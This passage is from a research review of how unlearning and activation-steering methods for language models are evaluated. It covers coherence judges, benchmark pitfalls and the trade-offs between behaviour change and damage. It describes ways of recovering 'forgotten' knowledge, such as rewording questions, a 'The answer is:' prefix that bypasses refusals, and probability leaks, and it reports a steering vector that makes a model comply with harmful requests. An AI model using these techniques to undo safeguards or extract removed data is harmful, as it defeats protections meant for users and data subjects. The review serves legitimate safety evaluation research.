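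They attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so whatever training takes from one answer must go to others. Suppose the model gives the original wording 80%, a paraphrase 15% and everything else 5%. If training removes the original wording and the rest keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 75%. In their measurements, gradient ascent first shifted probability to such likely alternatives and later drove their probability down too, while NPO left the probability on them.

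The proposed remedy is to train against the model's own likely answers as well as the original one. When a 1-billion-weight model had to forget 10% of the authors, the better of the method's two versions scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained model. For an 8-billion-weight model, the improvement over NPO was much smaller: the method scored 0.64, NPO 0.63 and the retrained model 0.65.

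Li and colleagues also had a judge rate the unlearned model's answers from 0 to 5 on naturalness and on how far their meaning had moved from the original. The naturalness rating catches "always", and the meaning rating catches "English". But "I don't know" would score well on both, so these ratings cannot distinguish a model that refuses from one that has forgotten. Rating the retrained model's answers the same way would give a target score, instead of rewarding ever greater distance from the original.

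A judge is also useful before unlearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) used one to check which questions the original model could answer, because a wrong answer after unlearning is evidence of forgetting only if the model could answer correctly before.

### Damage close to the forget set

Maini and colleagues found that the damage was worst for knowledge closest to the forget set. When they removed ten authors from Llama-2-7B with Gradient Difference, ROUGE-L dropped sharply on the retained invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. A retain test made up of world facts would have shown almost no damage.

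*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore tests three kinds of content separately: the forget set, closely related material that the model should retain, and general material. One topic in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* is Steve Jobs's medical history, for which related material could include the products he launched at Apple. Outside a constructed benchmark, someone has to find this material and decide where the forget set ends, which Maini and colleagues expect to be difficult.

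Retain questions can also be too easy. TOFU measures utility with questions about the same retained authors that Gradient Difference trains on. A model can keep those answers while losing others. The questions about real authors and world facts are a better check because Gradient Difference doesn't train on them, but these are also short questions with short answers, so they may not reveal damage to ordinary writing.

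Scholten and colleagues looked for that kind of damage after NPO. A model made to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" in a sentence about someone else. They measured the probability the model assigned to words from the TOFU forget set where those words occurred in Wikipedia text. After NPO, the probabilities were on average 0.12 lower than in a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, and some fell from almost 1 to nearly 0.

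Unlearning can also make a model refuse questions it should still answer. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set also tended to say it in response to common-sense questions. A retain test that only compares the probabilities of listed options could miss this, because the model has no chance to refuse.

### Missing answers and missing knowledge

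A model's failure on the forget set does not show that the knowledge is gone, even if the model answers everything else well. Yoon and colleagues, whose argument centres on this point, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without specified data, and to use words such as "suppression" or "refusal" for methods that control a model's output. They note that researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content by rewording a question, asking it in another language, fine-tuning the model a little, or storing its weights at lower precision.

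Their objection extends to how researchers use the benchmarks. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later studies dropped that comparison and just counted missing answers. A model that refuses every question then gets a perfect forget score, although a retrained model would often give a partly correct or reasonable answer.

An unlearning method can even leak an answer by suppressing it too strongly. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions and checked which option the unlearned model gave the lowest probability. After unlearning with NPO, that option was often the right answer when its probability was very small, so an attacker could recover the fact by picking it. A score well below the 25% expected from guessing is therefore evidence that the model retains information about the answers.

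Some researchers look inside the model instead. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's activations, to compare what a late layer contains with what the model answers. It concludes that suppressing an output does not necessarily remove the knowledge behind it. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) measures how scattered the activations for a concept become, which doesn't require attacking the model, and reports that this predicts some aspects of how well the unlearning holds up. A successful probe is stronger evidence that knowledge remains if the same probe fails on a retrained model, since a probe may otherwise pick up clues unrelated to the forget set.

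Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made that comparison with ten retrained models. They studied image classifiers, not language models, and removed one class of images. Their similarity score for activations, CKA, is 1 when two models arrange the images the same way. The last column compares each model with the retrained ones on the forgotten images.

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | Similarity to retrained models |
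|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.87% | 0.087 |
| UNSIR | 0% | 27.55% | 0.017 |

The last three rows are unlearning methods, and all score 0% on the forgotten class. UNSIR did so by wrecking the model. SSD kept the other classes almost intact, but its activations were hardly closer to a retrained model's than the original's were. Amnesiac's were much further away. A difference from the retrained model can mean either that knowledge remains or that the method has scrambled the activations. Yong and colleagues therefore also retrained models on a few of the forgotten images, and report that those with mismatched activations were at risk of recovering the class quickly.

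Whether it is enough to keep knowledge out of a model's output depends on why someone wants it removed. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to suppress it in the output. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which the internal trace of the knowledge is weakened but may still allow partial recovery. Yoon and colleagues accept that suppressing a fact in the output is often enough, but they object to papers that claim deletion and test only whether the fact still appears there.

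### Collapse on purpose

Most unlearning methods try to avoid degenerate output. Scholten and colleagues instead propose causing a breakdown deliberately, but only on questions whose answers the model should forget. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, uses the decline that occurs when a model trains on its own text. Here "collapse" means only that the model's answers to a question lose most of their variety.

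Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a forget question and have the model write several answers.
2. Give each answer a reward of r = 1 − ROUGE-L, measured against the original model's answer, so that less similar answers earn more.
3. Choose one answer at random, with a probability proportional to exp(r/τ). A small τ strongly favours the highest reward.
4. Train the model on the chosen answer and, at the same time, on correct answers from the retain set.

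Suppose three answers have rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. If τ is 0.1, the method picks the third more than 99% of the time. The next round starts from a model more likely to give similar answers. The method never trains against the original answer, so it has no loss that can grow without limit. It also doesn't require a written copy of the private facts.

Scholten and colleagues tested Partial Model Collapse on TOFU with 20 authors to forget, using three models of up to 12 billion weights and trying 100 combinations of settings for each method. It gave a better trade-off between forgetting and utility than gradient ascent, Gradient Difference, NPO and training on refusals. They report minimal to negligible effects on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The Wikipedia test found no systematic change in the probabilities of forget-set words. Utility dropped considerably at the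 moment of collapse and then recovered, so stopping before the recovery could leave a damaged model.

The method also held up better in a test that sampled 100 answers per question and scored the worst leak, and in one that began the answer with "The answer is:". That opening bypassed the refusals of a model trained to say "I don't know" and revealed much of the information the model still retained.

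The forgetting results are less convincing than the utility results because the method is trained on nearly the same measure used to evaluate it, with ROUGE-L determining both the reward and the forget score. An answer such as "She mainly writes in English" would earn a reward of about 0.8 even though it reveals the fact. Text repeated in a loop would earn the full reward, and the unlearned models did often end up producing gibberish, invented facts or refusals. The researchers did not try to make the answers coherent, and suggest that a different reward could penalise gibberish.

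Gibberish has another disadvantage when it appears only in answers about one person. It can reveal that someone had that person's data removed, which a retrained model's plausible wrong answer would not. Scholten and colleagues claim only to remove information from outputs. They think current tests cannot settle the harder question of whether their models are closer to ones that never saw the data.

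## Steering: behaviour and coherence change together

Researchers can set a steering vector to any strength, so they can test the same model at several strengths and plot the intended change in behaviour against the damage. They can also find the strength at which the text starts to become incoherent.

### How contrastive activation addition works

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, builds its vector from pairs of opposite answers to the same question. To steer sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a question might include the user's opinion. One answer agrees with that opinion and the other does not. The model reads the question with each answer in turn, and the researcher records the activations at the answer token, h⁺ and h⁻. For N pairs, the vector is the average difference:

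v = (1/N) × [(h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + (h₂⁺ − h₂⁻) + … + (h_N⁺ − h_N⁻)]

Subtraction removes what the two texts share, such as the topic, and averaging cancels differences that vary between pairs. If two pairs differ by (2, −1) and (2, 1), the average is (2, 0). But anything that always accompanies the behaviour stays in the average. If every agreeing answer were also friendlier, the vector would include friendliness too.

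Steering adds αv, the steering vector v multiplied by a number α, to the residual stream at one layer while the model generates text. The residual stream is the running total of activations to which every layer adds its output. A positive α strengthens the target behaviour and a negative α weakens it. All later layers read from the residual stream, so the vector can affect much more than that behaviour.

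The value of α does not by itself describe how strong the steering is, because vectors and activations differ in size between layers and models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports a relative strength:

η = |α| × length of the vector / typical length of the activations at that layer

With α = 2 and a vector of length 5, η is 10% where the typical activation length is 100 and 50% where it is 20.

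### A strength curve for harmful answers

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that arises from a narrow change. Earlier work found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could have the same effect.

They built their vector by comparing two models instead of two answers. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then ran the same programming requests, without the answers, through the trained and original models. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two. They added it to the original model and tested whether that model complied with the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test.

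Language models scored each response for harmfulness and coherence. A response counted as misaligned only if it scored above zero for harmfulness and above 50 out of 100 for coherence. The table shows the results of steering the first 16 of the model's 64 layers.

| Strength | Coherence above 50 | Harmful and coherent | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 (100%) | 1 (0.3%) | 94.1 |
| 2 | – | 27 (8.6%) | – |
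| 2.5 | – | 117 (37.4%) | – |
| 3 | 63 (20.1%) | 40 (12.8%) | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 (1.3%) | 0 (0%) | 4.3 |

The count of harmful, coherent responses is almost the same at strengths 1 and 5. At strength 1, the model wrote readable answers, but only one was harmful. At strength 5, it wrote hardly any readable answers. For one prompt, it repeated the same formatting tag over and over at strength 3 and produced little more than end-of-text markers at strength 5. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the decline in harmful responses as a return to safe behaviour.

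The measured rate of harmful responses also depends on the denominator. At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent responses (63%) were harmful, but these made up only 12.8% of all responses. The lower figure counts broken responses as harmless. We can apply the higher one to all responses only if we assume that the broken ones would have been harmful just as often, which nobody can check. At strength 5, none of the four coherent responses was harmful, but with so few, the true rate could be as high as about 53%.

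Reporting only the harmfulness rate would not solve the problem. StrongREJECT computes harmfulness as

harmfulness = (1 − r)(c + u − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and u rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the response is. A refusal scores zero, but so does nonsense that refuses nothing and gets the lowest rating on both scales.

The harmful rate and the coherent rate do not determine the joint rate either. If half the responses are harmful and half are coherent, the share that are both could be anything from 0% to 50%. A study therefore needs to report all three rates.

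As a control, Cao and colleagues built a second vector from a model trained on secure code and added it to layers 22 to 25 at strength 3. The steered model produced no harmful responses on StrongREJECT or on HEx-PHI, a similar test with 300 requests. It was clearly still working, since 612 of its 613 responses were coherent. The result is weaker evidence that the content of the code made the difference, because the researchers did not scale the two vectors to the same length, and the secure-code vector may have disturbed the model less.

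The insecure-code vector at the same layers and strength made 23.3% of StrongREJECT responses harmful and coherent, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on insecure code. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the training used to derive the vector. For this model, the difference is only 11 responses, and the paper elsewhere reports 33.5% for what appears to be the same steering setting, a discrepancy of 32 responses. The five other models they tested are better evidence for the conclusion, because all five gave more responses that were both harmful and coherent when steered than when trained.

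### Coherence judges

Most coherence scores come from another language model, called a judge, and depend on how its instructions define coherence. Cao and colleagues used such judges, as did Izawa and colleagues. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) also used them in *Mind the Performance Gap*, where they steered models towards styles such as humour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used them in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, where they steered models back to honesty or compassion after a malicious instruction.

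| Study | Judge | Scale | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0–100 | Confusion, irrelevance to the question |
| Izawa and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 0–100 | Confusion, unclear writing, invented facts |
| Sprejer and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 1–5 | Poor organisation, unclear purpose, ignoring the prompt |
| Herbster and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 0–100 | Poor fluency, structure or grammar |

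A grammatical answer to the wrong question could score well under Herbster and colleagues' definition of coherence and badly under Cao and colleagues'. The definition can also create a trade-off between behaviour and coherence. One of the six personas in Izawa and colleagues' study is supposed to invent facts, so a vector that produces this persona lowers coherence by definition.

Smaller changes in wording could also shift the scores, which researchers can check by having the judge score the same answers under reworded instructions. In a related check, Herbster and colleagues asked their judge to compare answers in pairs, and this ranked the steering strengths in the same order as the scores did. But both tests used the same judge, so any systematic errors it makes would affect both. Comparing the judge's ratings with human ones is a more independent check, and Izawa and colleagues report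 that the two were consistent for their judge.

On Cao and colleagues' scale, a score of 50 describes an answer that is partly coherent but confused or rambling. With a cut-off at 50, an answer that scores 51 counts in full and one that scores 49 doesn't count. The choice of cut-off matters most at intermediate strengths, where many answers may score close to 50. At strength 3, a somewhat different cut-off would probably have changed little. The 63 passing responses must have averaged between 50 and 100, and the overall mean was 26.4, so the other 250 must have averaged between about 8 and 20.

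A judge can also mistake odd content for broken text. When a user asked for fake shop reviews, the model trained on insecure code wrote code for a web page, and its response scored 0.8 out of 100 for coherence. The code was off-topic but recognisable, though the response also contained repeated formatting markers, which may also have lowered the score. The same model put a false story about a politician inside code in another response, which passed with a score of 67.

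This affects the comparison between steering and training. If the trained model answers in code more often and the judge treats some of those answers as incoherent, they are left out of its misalignment rate. On StrongREJECT, Cao and colleagues gave the trained model's answers an average score of 40 out of 100 for unrequested code, compared with 11 for the steered model's. But they averaged only over harmful answers that passed the coherence threshold, so these averages also leave out any code that the judge considered incoherent.

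Judges can miss damage that occurs late in an answer. Cao and colleagues cut off HEx-PHI responses at 256 tokens and StrongREJECT responses at 600, so a loop that would have started later could not lower the score. One steered response that broke off mid-sentence scored 93.

### Coherence, accuracy and fluency

Sprejer and colleagues measured how often incoherent answers are also wrong. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire that finds the features that distinguish examples with the requested behaviour from those without it, then changes the values of those features instead of adding a CAA vector. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many parts that people can try to interpret.

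The models answered 171 MMLU questions, writing out their reasoning before each answer, while the researchers steered them towards 14 behaviours. For comparison, the researchers also requested each behaviour in the prompt. Behaviour and coherence scores are out of 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama-8B, prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
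| Llama-8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama-70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama-70B, prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama-70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance, but it barely changed the average behaviour score, especially on the larger model, so it had little chance to do damage. Results also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. With Auto Steer, Llama-8B scored 60.8% when steered to be concise and 24.7%, no better than guessing, when steered to be educational. The study used only Auto Steer's default strength, and a lower setting might have done less harm.

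Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 for Llama-8B and 0.307 for Llama-70B. The least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent 70% to 90%. Differences in coherence account for only about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in whether an answer was right.

The scoring method probably created part of this correlation. Answers counted as wrong if they didn't mark the final choice with a tag, and incoherent answers were much more likely to lack the tag. Sprejer and colleagues infer that steering disrupts the model's reasoning as well as its writing, but the same pattern would appear if the model could still select the right option and only failed to write the tag. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four options would help distinguish these explanations.

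These losses contrast with the nearly stable MMLU scores of Izawa and colleagues' incoherent models. One likely reason is that Sprejer and colleagues asked for written reasoning before the answer, so incoherent reasoning could lead to a wrong answer. The two groups also steered their models differently.

Izawa and colleagues got no early warning from the other standard tests either. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell modestly, and only at strengths above those at which coherence collapsed. Coherence fell faster when the vector strengthened a persona than when it suppressed one, yet the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B's text rose by similar amounts in both directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity followed coherence more closely.

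### Comparing methods at the same coherence

A weak setting can make any steering method look safe, so a fair comparison has to cover a range of strengths. An operating frontier shows the largest behaviour change that a method achieves at each level of damage. Izawa and colleagues condense this curve into one number. Let t(c) be the highest persona score among all settings with a coherence of at least c. Their score is

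score = average of t(c) for c from 80 to c_max

where c_max is the highest coherence that every method in the comparison can reach.

Suppose that a method has three settings and c_max is 95.

| Setting | Persona score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 95 |
| Medium | 60 | 85 |
| Strong | 90 | 70 |

The best available persona score is 60 between coherence levels of 80 and 85, and 20 between 85 and 95. The average is (5 × 60 + 10 × 20) / 15, or about 33. The strong setting contributes nothing because its coherence is below 80.

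Izawa and colleagues used this score to compare different places in the network to add a vector. They suspected that adding it to the residual stream also amplifies unrelated information, so they looked for the parts of the network where personas first appear. In both main models, they found three attention heads (small units that carry information from one token to another) that contributed strongly to every persona. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, steering only those heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream at the end of the layer.

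The three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 on Llama-3.1-8B. The exceptions on Llama occurred when the vector strengthened safety-related personas, such as evil or sycophantic ones. In larger models with other designs, the relevant heads were spread over several layers. The score ignores everything below a coherence of 80, so a different minimum could also change which method scores best.

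### Conversations of several turns

A reply can be coherent on its own and still repeat what the model said earlier in the conversation. Herbster and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They used a malicious instruction to make the models dishonest or dismissive, and steered them in the opposite direction.

They compared uniform steering, which adds the same vector at every token, with two selective methods. Both selective methods measure how far each token's activations point in the desired direction and leave the token alone if the value, p, is above a threshold, m. Below the threshold, one method moves the activations to a fixed target. The other reflects them across the threshold:

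h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v̂

Here v̂ is the steering direction, scaled to length 1. With m = 0 and α = 1, a token at −3 moves to 3, a token at −0.1 moves to 0.1, and a token at 2 stays where it is. The method therefore makes large changes only where the activations are far from the desired side.

Herbster and colleagues chose the settings with the best behaviour score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of a model with a benign instruction. They then ran conversations in which an unsteered copy of the model played the user, for five turns in the honesty test and ten in the compassion test. Uniform steering produced a lot of repetition within and between replies, while the selective methods produced substantially less and still maintained the desired behaviour.

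The researchers measured repetition between turns as the share of sentences that closely resembled an earlier one and the share of four-token sequences that had already appeared. Both tend to rise as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers also measured unsteered conversations. Neither measure can detect contradictions between turns. The selective methods also preserved scores on general benchmarks better than uniform steering did, although Llama lost some capability when the fixed-target method steered it towards honesty.

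### Settings fixed before the final test

If researchers try many strengths and report the best one, they may report a setting that looked good by luck. Raj's study of CAA guards against this by fixing every setting before the final test. It covers seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each behaviour, the procedure was as follows:

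1. Build a CAA vector at every layer from one set of examples.
2. Use a second set to choose the layer where steering changes the behaviour most.
3. At that layer, test strengths from −2 to 2 on the behaviour and on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag.
4. Choose the strength with the largest behaviour change that stays within a limit on lost accuracy.
5. Fix the layer and strength, then test them on new examples and new benchmark questions.

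The limits were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A setting passed only if it stayed within the limit on every benchmark, even at the lower end of the confidence interval. If no strength passed, the procedure left the model unsteered. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions gave 56 cases at each limit.

| Limit | Cases with steering | Behaviour change held up | Accuracy stayed within limit | Both |
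|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering changed behaviour about as much on new examples as on those used to choose the settings. It raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on the new examples and 12.5 on the others. Most failures at the 1-point limit were failures to meet the accuracy requirement.

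Raj acknowledges that some of those failures may be noise. If steering corrects 30 of 1,500 MMLU answers and makes 30 others wrong, accuracy stays the same, but the 95% interval for the change in accuracy still extends about 1 point below zero. A harmless setting can therefore pass or fail depending on which questions are used.

Raj also checked whether other vectors could produce the same behaviour changes. For each of the 109 different settings across the three limits, Raj tested 20 control vectors of each kind. One kind was random vectors of matched length. Another was vectors built from the same examples, with the two answers swapped at random in about half the pairs. A third was random vectors scaled to disturb the model's next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did.

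| Control | What it matches | Settings where CAA beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Length | 96% |
| Shuffled pairs | Length and source examples | 72% |
| Rescaled random vector | Disturbance on unrelated prompts | 84% |

All three controls had an average effect close to zero. Individual shuffled vectors steered more strongly than random ones, probably because random swaps rarely cancel the behaviour completely. Scaling up what remains to full length can then produce a vector that steers noticeably in either direction. These results show that the behaviour change depends on the learned direction. It is unclear whether the loss of accuracy also depends on it, because Raj reports only the controls' effects on behaviour.

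The fixed settings still failed on tests that were not used to choose them. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The test used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.6%, and it rose more at greater relative strengths (rank correlation 0.82). The three benchmarks used to choose the settings are all multiple-choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution.

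The behaviour changes did not always carry over to free writing. In the main tests, the models chose between two answers. Raj then had them answer 24 open questions per behaviour, and a judge scored the behaviour in each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing which setting had produced it.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
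| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not make the models refuse more, and they hallucinated slightly more than before even when the vector was meant to reduce hallucination. Raj had not checked the judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences in this table are uncertain.

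The scores also exclude some of the worst outputs. If an answer had not ended after 4,096 tokens, Raj removed it before judging, along with the other two answers to the same question. This removed 12 of 288 sets of answers (4%), all from Llama 3.1. For that model, 7 of 24 answers had not ended by the limit when the vector steered against refusal, and 5 of 24 when it steered towards hallucination. Raj reports these counts separately. The judge rated only the target behaviour, so answers that ended but made little sense could still count towards the averages.
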